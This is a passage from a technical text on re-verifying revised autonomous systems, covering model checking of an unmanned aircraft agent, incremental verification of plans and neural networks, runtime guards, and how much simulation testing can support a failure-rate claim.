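2. The Executive orders the taxi route. Property 17 applies at this moment, and the fuel belief is still there.
3. The Executive asks for a route to the destination and, in the corrected version, deletes the fuel belief.
4. The Planner returns a route, and the Executive orders it. Property 18 applies at this moment.

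Property 17 should still hold, because the deletion comes after the action that the property governs. Property 18 is less certain. None of the three fuel updates falls between steps 3 and 4, so the Executive seems to order the cruise route without any belief of the form fuel(level, …). If property 18 refers to that belief, the correction made the property false. The faulty version would have satisfied it only because it never deleted the old reading.

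However, property 18 as printed refers to fuel(cruise, level, M), while the plan deletes fuel(level, F, N). If these are separate beliefs, the deletion does not affect the one the property needs. The checker printed no beliefs of the form fuel(cruise, …) at the end of the faulty run, but the Executive may have held one earlier and removed it. The published plans are only part of the program and do not settle the question. They also leave property 19 open. The Executive receives a new fuel level before the approach, but the plans do not show whether it deletes that level before or after it orders the approach route.

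Even if property 18 fails, the aircraft may still be safe. The Executive passes the fuel level to the Planner before it deletes the belief, so the Planner can take the fuel into account when it computes the route. The engineers might then decide to rewrite the formula so that it requires a fuel check before the route request, but they would learn that they had this decision to make only by running the check again. If each of the other 22 properties took as long as the fuel property, checking them all would take less than two days of computing time.

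Webster and colleagues had repeated their checks more widely after the earlier redesign that let the Executive turn left when an oncoming pilot did. They had rewritten the sensor unit so that its messages included the other aircraft's apparent intention, and had added several plans. They then checked the three new head-on rules, as well as the rules on turns near an aerodrome and on clearance to taxi, whose wording had not changed.

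The aerodrome rule was worth including because it can conflict with collision avoidance. Aircraft near an aerodrome normally turn left, while the rule for a head-on encounter is to turn right. In another test, the researchers deliberately removed the priority that the Executive gave to avoidance. The altered agent started to turn right, away from the intruder, and then turned left to follow its route. The researchers found the error by model checking the head-on rule, although the mistake was in how the program combined two tasks that each worked separately.

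Their account also shows why engineers should keep the exact formulas that they gave to the tool. For the Gwendolen agent, the clearance rule appears in print as

□( B(exec, taxiing) ⇒ ¬B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven) )

This formula would allow the aircraft to taxi only when it believed it had no clearance. The negation sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the version for a simpler model in the same report does not have it. But an engineer who copied the formula to repeat the check would be testing the opposite of the rule.

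### A separation of 500 feet

The other correction began with a low-flying rule that an aircraft must not fly closer than 500 feet to "any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". The general rule about collisions gives no distance, so Webster and colleagues assumed that 500 feet is also the minimum safe distance between two aircraft in flight.

They had already checked one version of this rule, in which the sensor warns that another aircraft may come within 500 feet and the Executive must eventually start to avoid it. That version does not represent distances, so it cannot show whether the manoeuvre leaves enough room. To check that, they needed an environment model in which aircraft have positions.

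The researchers built a simple model from a recorded simulator flight in which VEC123 met an intruder head-on, turned right, passed it and turned back. They noted VEC123's heading before the manoeuvre and after each turn, and the time between the end of one turn and the end of the next. In the model, both aircraft have a speed, heading, latitude and longitude, neither changes altitude, and the intruder never reacts. The researchers also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoidance, so the result concerns a smaller agent than the one that flies the whole mission. To apply the result to the full Executive, somebody would have to show that none of the omitted plans can interfere, as the landing plan did in the low-fuel example.

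The property was

□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)

The model gives the Executive the belief separationUnsafe if and only if the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. A real aircraft might have no sensor that could supply this belief so reliably. The model uses the belief to represent distance in a logic whose statements are about beliefs.

The researchers first checked the property with a sensor range of 20,000 feet, then let the range vary from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The property held at every range tested. Webster and colleagues report in *Towards Certification* that the aircraft passed at a distance of 1,129 feet with the longest range and 944 feet with the shortest.

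When they compared the first figure with the simulator, they found that the simulated aircraft had passed at 820 feet, 309 feet closer. One difference was that the aircraft turned 10.6 degrees instantly in the environment model but gradually, at 0.83 degrees a second, in the simulator. The gradual turn takes about 13 seconds, during which the aircraft moves sideways more slowly than in the model. At an assumed speed of 100 knots, this reduces its sideways movement by about 200 feet.

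The researchers added the measured turn rate to the model, and the separation fell by exactly that amount:

| | How the aircraft turns | Closest approach with a 20,000-foot sensor range |
|---|---|---|
| First environment model | instantly | 1,129 feet |
| Revised environment model | at 0.83 degrees a second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | according to its flight dynamics | 820 feet |

They then ran the model checker again over the same sensor ranges, and the 500-foot rule still held. The second check was necessary even though nobody had changed the agent, because the first had assumed the aircraft could turn instantly.

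### What the remaining 109 feet could mean for a redesign

The revised model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet. Webster and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a real aircraft has to roll before it can turn. They left rolling out of their model because of constraints on the project. The difference did not affect the verdict for the aircraft they were studying, since both 929 and 820 feet are well above 500.

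They compared the first model with the simulator only at the longest sensor range. At the shortest range, the model gave 944 feet. If the simulator's result were again 309 feet lower, the aircraft would pass at 635 feet. This would still satisfy the rule, but by a much smaller margin, and nobody has reported flying that case in the simulator.

A redesign could eliminate the remaining margin. Suppose the manufacturer fits a cheaper sensor that detects other aircraft at about 13,800 feet. In the first model, the separation fell almost in proportion to the sensor's range. If the same relationship holds and the gradual turn again reduces the separation by 200 feet, the revised model would give a separation of about 580 feet. The model checker would report that the aircraft obeys the rule. But if the model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, the aircraft in the simulator would pass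 at 471 feet and break the rule.

These figures are extrapolations, meant to show that an error in the environment model may be harmless for one version of an aircraft and decisive for the next. The engineers could build the known error into the property by defining separationUnsafe as anything under 609 feet rather than 500. But the error could grow beyond 109 feet if the new aircraft flew faster or rolled more slowly. After a change to the sensor, the airframe or the flight controls, the engineers would have to compare the model with the simulator again to know what margin to use.

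### Why more realism can mean less coverage

A simple on-off alert can stand for an intruder at any speed and on any course, so it suits some checks better than the realistic environment model, which covers far fewer situations. The check of the 500-foot rule, for example, covered one intruder on one course, with 1,001 different sensor ranges.

Webster and colleagues suggest also varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading. But if each could take 100 values, there would be about a billion encounters to examine, compared with 1,001 in the original check. The checker would still examine only the values that the engineers had chosen. Skipping the values in between is probably harmless for small steps in the sensor range, since one metre changed the separation by only about a fifth of a foot in the first model. It would be more worrying for a variable that can make the agent choose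 a different plan.

Webster and colleagues acknowledge that checking a single encounter may look equivalent to an ordinary test. They reply that the model checker examines the property at every step and prints the states that led to any violation. This helps find faults, but the check still covers only one encounter. When the researchers ran the same program outside the model checker, it picked the sensor range pseudo-randomly, as an ordinary simulation might.

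The two kinds of model therefore suit different changes. The on-off model is more likely to reach the combination of signals in which a plan newly added to the Executive causes a problem, but only a model with distances can show the effect of changing how tightly the aircraft turns.

### Letting each method correct the others

In the aircraft study, the simulator revealed an error in the environment model, and the model checker found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, later turned this use of simulation and model checking to check each other into a general method. They added experiments on a real machine and called the method corroborative verification and validation.

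Their example is a robot called BERT 2, which hands an object to a person as part of a manufacturing task. They wrote a formal model of the handover by hand and analysed it with a probabilistic model checker, ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated human co-worker, and experimented with the robot itself in the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The formal check can explore every state of its model but leaves out most of the physics. The experiments include all of the physics, but time, money and the volunteers' safety limit their number. Simulation can cover more cases than the experiments and includes more of the physics than the formal check.

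Each method needs its own version of the requirements as well as of the robot. The experimenters work from ordinary text, the simulator contains small programs that test whether a condition holds, and the model checker uses logical formulas. The formulas are the most precise but the least expressive. For instance, a requirement that the user should be satisfied is hard to write as anything but text.

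If the methods disagree about a requirement, the engineers have to find out why. If the formal check fails, for example, the robot's design may be wrong, the formal model may misrepresent a sound design, or somebody may have translated the requirement badly. If the design is wrong, the engineers can try a change in the formal model and then update the simulator and the test rig to match. They can use the three techniques in any order, but after correcting any model or requirement they need to check again, possibly with a different technique. In the handover study, the results disagreed at first, and Webster and colleagues refined their models and requirements until all three methods agreed.

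Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. If one person misreads a safety standard and writes the misreading into the text, the simulator and the formula, all three can agree and be wrong. Engineers can also create agreement by adjusting one model to fit another. The Liverpool group took the turn rate in its revised aircraft model from the simulator, so the match between their turns was no evidence that either was right. The separation of 929 feet was better evidence, because the group had not adjusted the model to produce it. But an error in the simulator's turn rate would have passed into the environment model, and without a real aircraft to measure, the researchers had no independent way to detect it.

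## When part of an old proof can be reused

The designers of VEC123 could have rechecked all their properties in about two days of computing, so they would have gained little by working out which checks to skip. An agent that changes its own plans in the middle of a task may have less than a second to recheck them. Formally verifying a neural network can be so slow that developers who must start again after every update rely on ordinary tests instead.

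Researchers have found several ways to avoid verifying a revised agent from scratch. Sometimes the old conclusion carries over to the new version. In other cases engineers can reuse only the steps the verification tool took to reach that conclusion, which makes the new check faster, but its result isn't known until the check ends.

### Changes that cannot break a rule

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied agents that learn by changing their own plans and must verify each change before acting on it. Her running example is a planetary mission in which a far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. Each machine's plan is a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow is labeled with the actions that move the machine from one state to the next. Her traces are sequences of actions rather than states, but the reasoning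 about them is the same.

She considers two kinds of rule. An invariance property forbids something at all times:

□¬( I-deliver ∧ L-transmit )

Here ∧ means "and", so the intermediary rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. A response property requires one event to follow another:

□( F-deliver ⇒ ◇L-receive )

Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The unmanned aircraft's 500-foot separation rule is an invariance property, and its rule to enter the emergency-avoid phase after an alert is a response property.

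Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Deleting an arrow, or narrowing the condition on it, only removes traces, so by the refinement theorem every rule that held before still holds. Gordon explains that a deletion between an event and its required response removes the whole trace, including the event, so it doesn't leave the event without its response. The learner must still make sure that the new plan permits at least one trace, because a plan that permits none satisfies every rule.

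An agent can also move an action from one arrow to another that already leaves the same state. This makes no new action reachable, so invariance properties still hold, but response properties may fail. In one of Gordon's examples, action *a* takes the agent from state 2 to state 3, and *d* must eventually follow *a*. If the agent moves *a* to an arrow that leads back to state 2, it can repeat *a* forever and never perform *d*.

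Her results for a single plan are as follows.

| Change to the plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or narrow its condition | still hold | still hold |
| Move an action to an existing arrow from the same state, or make it lead back to that state | still hold | check again |
| Add an arrow or widen its condition | check again | check again |
| Move an action to a new arrow that leads to another state | check again | check again |

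If several agents keep separate plans, deleting and narrowing are the only edits that remain safe without a check. In the original mission plan, if the intermediary rover receives samples while the lander transmits, the rover moves to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it stays in the transmitting state instead. The lander can do nothing new on its own, but Gordon points out that the two machines can now reach a joint state in which the rover is delivering and the lander is still transmitting. In that state, her diagrams allow two actions to happen together that must not, so the edit breaks a rule about the group even though it is harmless in the lander's own plan.

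### Searching only where something changed

For changes that do need a check, Gordon's general method starts the search where the altered arrow begins and skips any starting state that the previous check never reached. It first follows only the altered action, then everything that can come after it. The change cannot affect what happened earlier, so the method finds every new violation of an invariance or response property. It does not work for rules about what must happen beforehand, such as "a request must precede every delivery". It also takes as long as a full check in the worst case, because everything may come after the change.

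A much quicker test is available when the agent only widens the condition on one arrow in a single plan. For an invariance property, the test rejects the change if any added action is forbidden. For a response property, it rejects the change if the added actions would call for a new response, or if the arrow previously guaranteed a response and the added actions do not. The response test never approves a harmful change, but it can reject a harmless one because it does not check whether the response comes later in the trace.

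Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated plans for three agents with up to 45 states each, which gives about 91,000 joint states. After an arbitrary change to one of the largest plans, the search for violations of an invariance property took about half a millisecond, instead of 0.21 seconds for a full search. For response properties, rebuilding the joint plan and checking it took 0.09 seconds instead of 0.77.

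The most striking result was for response properties after an agent widened a condition. The full check took 48 minutes on average, while the quick test took about six millionths of a second, making it roughly half a billion times faster. Part of this gap arose because the full check listed every violation, more than 12,000 per run on average, and violations set off further searches, while the quick test only accepted or rejected the change. The general incremental method took 40 minutes on the same plans, and its advantage over the full check was not statistically significant.

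The quick test also wrongly rejected the change in a third of the runs with 25-state plans and half of those with 45-state plans. It rejected about 22 of the 30 changes to the 45-state plans, so most of those rejections were wrong. Gordon considers this acceptable because an agent could try many other changes in the time that one full check would take. An engineer who needs one particular correction can't substitute another change, and would have to run a full check after a rejection.

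*Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs hardware and software together, gives a more general condition for keeping old proofs. Its method records which premises each proof relies on. After a change, the verifier rechecks the altered statements and everything that depends on them. The remaining proofs stay sound if the verifier accepts a conclusion only after accepting its premises, and if the record of dependencies is complete and contains no loops, since a loop would let a proof support itself.

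Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to meet when an agent's plans interact. In the low-fuel example, an engineer who recorded only the avoidance plan as a premise would have kept the old result after adding the landing plan, even though it no longer held.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Programmers often rewrite code to make it faster or easier to read without meaning to change what it does. Godlin and Strichman proposed regression verification for such edits in 2009. The goal is to prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one, so nobody has to write a specification. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes the usual procedure. A tool builds a third program that gives both versions the same input and asserts that their outputs are equal. An ordinary verifier then tries to prove the assertion.

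Rice's theorem implies that no tool can do this for every pair of programs, but it is often manageable when the versions are similar. For example, if both call a function that the tool has already proved unchanged, the tool can assume that equal inputs give equal results without examining the function's contents. Functions that call themselves are harder, especially if one version goes through a list one item at a time and the other takes two. The 2022 paper handles such mismatches by automatically expanding some of the repeated calls until the two versions can be compared.

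If the equivalence proof succeeds, the new program's outputs have every property of the old program's outputs, including any faults. Suppose someone had tidied up VEC123's Executive before the researchers noticed that it failed to delete an old fuel reading. A proof that the two versions were equivalent would have been correct, and both would have kept the out-of-date reading. An equivalence proof is therefore only as useful as the evidence for the old version. Comparing outputs also doesn't cover inputs for which a program never finishes, so engineers need to check separately that the new version still responds.

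A correction is meant to change behaviour, so a proof of full equivalence should fail. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) lists several techniques for this case. Some prove that the versions agree under a stated condition, or limit the new check to behaviour the edit can affect. Another verifies the possible inputs one part at a time. For the fuel correction, engineers might try to prove that the two Executives make the same decisions whenever no decision depends on an old fuel reading, and then check the remaining cases against the properties. They would still have to examine property 18, since the correction may have removed a belief that the property requires.

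*Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs (Extended Version)* (2020) mentions techniques that prove only that both versions satisfy the same property. These suit an agent that may now choose a different safe route, but they require a written property, which plain regression verification does not need. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses language models in regression verification to infer contracts, which state what a piece of code requires and guarantees.

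### Changing a model that includes motion

A proof about an aircraft or a car may have to cover continuous motion as well as a program's decisions. Engineers call a model that combines the two a hybrid system. In *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning*, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer (2014) studied how to change such a model without discarding its proof. They proved that some kinds of edit always preserve safety, and for others they derive a proof obligation, a further statement that the engineer must prove for the particular model.

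Consider a simplified car that travels towards a barrier at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

In the original model, the controller brakes exactly when 40 metres remain, and the proof shows that the car does not hit the barrier. A real computer checks the distance only at intervals, so the designer replaces this controller with one that checks every half second. The car covers 10 metres between checks, so if it is 45 metres away at one check, it will be 35 metres away at the next, which is too late. The new controller must therefore brake if less than 50 metres remain at a check.

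The engineer can keep the proof that 40 metres are enough to stop, and must now prove that the car always starts to brake before it passes the 40-metre mark. This is simpler than proving the whole model again, but it depends on the same figures for speed and braking. If a mechanic fits weaker brakes, the stopping distance increases and the old proof no longer applies. In a real project, the saving depends on how much easier the new proof is than the original, and it may be small for a large change.

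### Neural networks with new weights

Neural networks are harder to recheck than most programs because an update tends to alter numbers throughout the network rather than a few lines of code. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the networks considered here, usually outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A typical property to prove is that small changes in the brightness of an image's pixels never change how the network classifies the image.

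Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN to recheck such properties after a change of weights. It works with verifiers that use a method called branch and bound:

1. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower limit for a number that must not be negative, such as the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one.
2. If the limit is zero or more, the property holds. A negative limit may mean only that the calculation was too rough, because the verifier had to approximate neurons that could be either on or off.
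3. The verifier then picks one of these neurons and splits the problem in two. The neuron is on in one part and off in the other, and the verifier computes a more precise limit for each part.
4. It continues until it has proved every part or found a real input that violates the property.

The splits form a tree, and the parts at the ends of its branches together cover all the inputs in question. IVAN saves this tree and, when the weights change, starts from the ends of the branches instead of the undivided problem. It recalculates every limit with the new weights, so the new result does not depend on the old network's result. The division remains valid because each neuron must still be either on or off. If the new weights make some part too difficult, the verifier splits it again.

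IVAN also measures how much each split improved the old limits. It removes splits that helped little and favours those that helped most. In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, checking from scratch required calculating nine limits. Reusing the whole tree reduced this to five, and reusing the improved tree to three.

The researchers tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory and time. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average as a check from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS-XU networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy checks became slightly slower because IVAN had to store the tree.

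The saving shrank when the researchers changed the weights more. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, IVAN was 4.4 times as fast after they rounded the weights to 16 bits but only 2.0 times as fast after they rounded to 8 bits. For their deepest image classifier, the figures were 3.2 and 1.25. Reusing the old tree without removing any splits slowed the check of one network.

Ugare and colleagues also proved how far the weights can change before the old tree may need further splits. Their theorem covers changes to the last layer only. If δ is the overall size of the change, the old tree is certain to be enough when

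δ ≤ |LB| / ( ‖C‖ · η )

LB is the lower limit from the old check, so its size is the safety margin. η is the largest possible size of the signal entering the last layer, and ‖C‖ measures how strongly the property depends on the outputs. Changing the last layer's weights by δ can move the number that LB bounds by at most δ · ‖C‖ · η, and the condition keeps this within the margin. For instance, if the margin is 2, η is 10 and ‖C‖ is 1, the weights could change by up to 0.2. The check may still be faster after changes to other layers, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

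IVAN also requires the new network to have the same architecture, because the tree refers to particular neurons. A developer who adds a layer has to start the proof again.

Another approach is to reuse the proof's conclusion. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and verifies all the networks whose weights lie within these intervals. After an update, the developer only has to check that the new weights are still within the intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but make the calculation less precise, and if they are too wide, the verifier can no longer prove the property. Developers therefore have to decide before the first proof how much change to allow for.

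Research in 2025 and 2026 still reuses parts of neural-network proofs, but much of it concerns several questions about one network rather than one question about a changed network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has shown to be impossible. If the next question concerns a smaller set of inputs or outputs, those combinations are still impossible and the verifier can skip them. This made checks up to 1.9 times as fast. Their theorem requires both questions to be about the same network, so a developer who retrains it cannot simply reuse the saved combinations. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) adapts IVAN's reuse of the ends of branches to successive questions about which parts of an input determine the network's answer.

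*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when reuse is worth the effort. The method uses templates, each of which is a set of ranges for the values at some layer of the network, with a proof that every combination of values within those ranges leads to an acceptable answer. If a new question produces only values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

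In a seven-layer network, a template after the third layer saves about four sevenths of the work for each question that fits it. If 30% of the questions fit, the total saving is about 17%, and the method is slower than ordinary verification if making and consulting the templates takes more work than that. Das and colleagues found that the share of questions that fit varied widely. When different questions leave different neurons undecided, a template broad enough to include them all is usually too imprecise to prove anything. The group's new tool estimates the benefit in advance and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

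These gains are modest compared with Gordon's, though the tasks are very different. For an aircraft with a neural network in its sensor, the evidence is most encouraging for small adjustments such as rounding the weights. Retraining on new images may change the weights far more, so the old tree will probably help less. The properties proved are also narrow. For example, a proof that slightly brightening the pixels of one image does not change its classification is no evidence that the sensor reports every intruder.

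### A guard whose proof outlasts the agent

The methods so far reduce the work of checking a revised agent. The filter that Jilk proposes would remove most of that work. In the notation used earlier, with G for this guard, the aim is to show that

A ∥ G ∥ E ⊨ P for every agent A

The proof assumes the agent could propose any action. A real agent proposes only some of those actions, so it is a refinement of the agent in the proof, and the property still holds. After a revision, developers only have to confirm that every action still passes through the guard. This is easiest when the guard is the last step before the actuators, where Jilk puts it.

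The guard has to replace a forbidden action rather than just block it, because an aircraft in flight keeps moving. Jilk suggests that in the worst case the guard could find a replacement by testing every possible action. This works only if an acceptable action always exists, so the guard has to intervene while one is still available. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 200 knots, or about 340 feet a second. The gradual turn in the VEC123 study took about 13 seconds, during which they would come roughly 4,400 feet closer. A guard that checked only one second ahead would not intervene until no available turn could keep them 500 feet apart.

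The proof of a suitable guard therefore depends on how quickly the aircraft can turn. If engineers retune the flight controls so that the aircraft turns more gently, they have to check the guard again, even though the agent and the guard's code have not changed. A new sensor that detects intruders later can also make a new check necessary. Jilk also notes that an agent that builds its own successor could pass the guard on only if the successor had the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings.

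Runtime monitors can check for some failures of these assumptions, as the monitor for the altered cruise control did. An aircraft's monitor might measure the rate of turn and raise an alarm if it falls below the rate assumed in the guard's proof. But a monitor can detect only failures that show up in its inputs. If it gets all its traffic data from the same sensor as the agent, it cannot detect an intruder that the sensor has missed. It would need a separate source, such as radio reports from other aircraft.

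Engineers also have to review the monitor when the assumptions change. For example, a monitor written for version 1 of the simplified Executive would not be designed to check for low-fuel warnings, so it would raise no alert when one triggered version 2's landing plan.

Even with a sound guard and working monitors, the revised agent may be useless. Suppose a new Planner prefers shorter routes, and most of them pass too close to other aircraft. The guard rejects one route after another, and the aircraft circles in clear airspace until it has to turn back for fuel. The guard's proof still holds and the aircraft obeys the separation rule throughout, but it never reaches its destination. To discover this problem, the engineers would have to fly the new version in simulation. They should record how often the guard overrides the agent and whether the aircraft completes its mission.

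## Testing the revised system again in simulation

Engineers who want to re-validate an aircraft in simulation, such as the one whose new Planner prefers shorter routes, can proceed roughly as follows:

1. Decide which outcomes to measure and what counts as a failure.
2. Choose the scenarios, including some aimed at the change.
3. Check that the simulator is accurate for the new design.
4. Run the old and new versions through the same scenarios.
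5. Compare the results and calculate what failure rate they support.
6. Search for failures that the chosen scenarios missed.

The engineers should finish the first two steps before they see any results. Otherwise they could easily find a reason to drop a scenario that the new version has just failed.

### Outcomes and scenarios

For the new Planner, the engineers might record the closest distance to any other aircraft, the delay against the flight plan, and whether the aircraft lands at its destination with enough fuel. They should report these separately, because excellent separation could offset long delays in a combined score.

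*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how developers of collision-avoidance systems measure the rate of alerts as well as safety, since a system that warns pilots constantly is of little use. They generate their scenarios from encounter models, statistical descriptions of how aircraft usually behave when they come close to each other, and test successive variants on the same standard sets of encounters. One set is for an aircraft that hovers while an intruder loiters, passes through, lands or takes off. If engineers gave VEC123 the ability to hover, they would need encounters like these, which its old tests had no reason to include.

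Other scenarios should target the change itself. For the new Planner, these are flights where the shortest route runs close to traffic. Every scenario that exposed an earlier fault, such as an arrival at Sumburgh with little fuel, is also worth keeping. The engineers have to separate these scenarios from the random sample, because only the random sample shows how often the aircraft would fail in normal use.

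The definition of a failure should stay the same for both versions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis using machine-learning perception. A safety function disengages the perception system if the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. When operators relax this function so that it acts later, the paper still uses the original limit to count failures. Relaxing that limit too could make the new version seem safer only because the standard had dropped.

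Engineers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a road vehicle that can allow a proposed manoeuvre or intervene, and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor may place too much trust in the software, even when trying to use the log cautiously.

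Needless interventions are hard to recognise, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without it, which they can do in a simulator by running the encounter again with the avoidance switched off.

### Whether the simulator is accurate for the new design

A simulator may be accurate for the old version and wrong for the new one, because a redesign can take the aircraft into conditions where nobody has compared the simulator with reality. Turning is a simple example. An aircraft has to bank in order to turn, and in a level turn the bank angle φ is given by

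tan φ = ωv / g

where ω is the rate of turn in radians per second, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 knots (51.4 metres per second), a turn of three degrees a second needs a bank of about 15 degrees. Doubling the rate of turn increases the bank to about 29 degrees, and the wings then have to produce lift equal to 114% of the aircraft's weight, compared with 104% before. The aircraft is closer to stalling, and its controls may respond differently.

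Cameron and colleagues' autopilot limits how steeply the aircraft can bank. If engineers had compared the simulator with real flights at the old limit, and then raised the limit so that the aircraft could avoid intruders more quickly, every hard avoidance turn would use a bank angle for which they had no flight measurements. The simulator would still report a separation in feet, without indicating that it was extrapolating. A faster aircraft raises the same problem because it must bank more steeply to turn at the same rate. At 200 knots, a turn of three degrees a second needs a bank of 29 degrees.

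As a precaution, the engineers can record the range of speeds, bank angles, weather and sensor distances in which the simulator has been compared with real data, and flag every run that leaves this range. They should be especially careful if they chose the new design from many candidates because it did best in the simulator, since part of its lead may come from an error in the simulator.

Real flights can fill some of the gaps. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers fly a small number of scripted encounters while still designing a system, and the results can lead them to change the design and how they test it. They flew two major tests of this kind for ACAS Xa, a recent collision-avoidance system, and later spent nine months evaluating it in flights across the United States. But because scripted encounters must keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, direct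 evidence is scarcest for the closest encounters, where an error in the simulator could matter most.

Researchers on automated driving call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap, the subject of the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). How small the gap has to be depends on the task. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes this point about simulated rain, which engineers can control and repeat exactly but still have to compare with real data. For instance, rain realistic enough to test braking distance might be useless for testing whether a camera can see a pedestrian.

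A comparison between simulation and reality also needs more than one measure. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compared results from a platform that combines virtual and physical driving tests with results from road tests, using correlation, size of error, complexity and frequency content. Correlation alone would be a poor guide, because a simulator that overestimated every separation by 109 feet, the error that remained in the VEC123 environment model, would still correlate perfectly with the true values. The paper concluded that the platform was highly credible, but a revised vehicle could behave in ways that the road tests did not include.

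*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five frameworks for assessing a simulation model and finds that they rely largely on what the model's supplier reports, with few ways to check it independently. All five were designed for single models, but a vehicle simulator combines many. Data for checking the combined simulator are often missing, particularly early in a design. This matters after a redesign because a new sensor model may be accurate by itself but work badly with the old flight model, for example if it sends its readings at the wrong times.

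Even after a careful comparison, engineers do not know how much to adjust a simulated failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists the effect of simulator accuracy on safety claims among the field's unsolved problems and, as a first step, gives one example of how to relate simulated and real test results.

### How many runs without a failure

Assume for now that the simulator is accurate. Let p be the probability that the new version fails in a randomly chosen scenario. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all succeed is

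(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the engineers want to show that p is below 1 in 1,000. They need enough runs that a version with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through all of them:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So they need 2,995 runs without a failure. This gives them 95% confidence in the claim, meaning that a version that did not meet the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this version meets the target. For small failure rates, n must be about 3/p.

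A target of this size is realistic for some systems. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives 1 failure in 1,000 demands as the requirement for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

Good systems can fail this test too. A version that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. The engineers can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but they then need 4,742 runs. If they correct the program after a failure, they have a new version, and under this method the count starts again from zero.

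The calculation also requires independent runs, drawn in proportion to how often each situation occurs in service. Repeating 30 encounters 100 times each, with slightly different sensor noise, produces 3,000 runs but much less evidence than 3,000 separate encounters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops cautious estimates for assessors who are unsure whether their runs are independent.

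### Why testing alone cannot show a rate of one in a billion

For the most serious failures, aircraft engineers often work to a target of one in a billion flight hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the corresponding calculation in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. With an acceptable rate λ and a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system, the failure-free time needed is

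T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion hours, the required test time T is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft would have to fly for roughly 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 flying day and night would take 342 years. After a change to the software, the test would have to start again.

Simulation can test only for the causes of failure that engineers have put into the simulator. If they ran 1,000 copies at 100 times real speed, they could complete 3 billion simulated flying hours in about three and a half years. But suppose that some combination of icing and sensor failure, which nobody has thought of, destroys the real aircraft once in every 10 million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. If the simulator doesn't include icing, those 3 billion hours would not reveal the problem. To rule out such omissions by testing, the engineers would need an enormous number of real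 flying hours, which they were using simulation to avoid.

This difficulty has been familiar since 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what an assessor can conclude from failure-free operation. If the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a probability of

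t / (t + x)

of running for another x hours without one. After 1,000 good hours, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore only even.

Evidence gathered before the tests can reduce the amount of testing needed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider a developer who is already 90% confident that a vehicle causes a fatal accident no more than once in 10 billion miles. To reach 95% confidence in the much weaker claim of one in 100 million, the developer needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident, compared with about 300 million without the prior belief. The same fourfold reduction would still leave the aircraft with some 750 million hours to fly. Testing can support a claim of one in a billion only if most of the confidence comes from other sources, such as proofs, independent backup systems and the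 record of similar designs.

### Running both versions through the same scenarios

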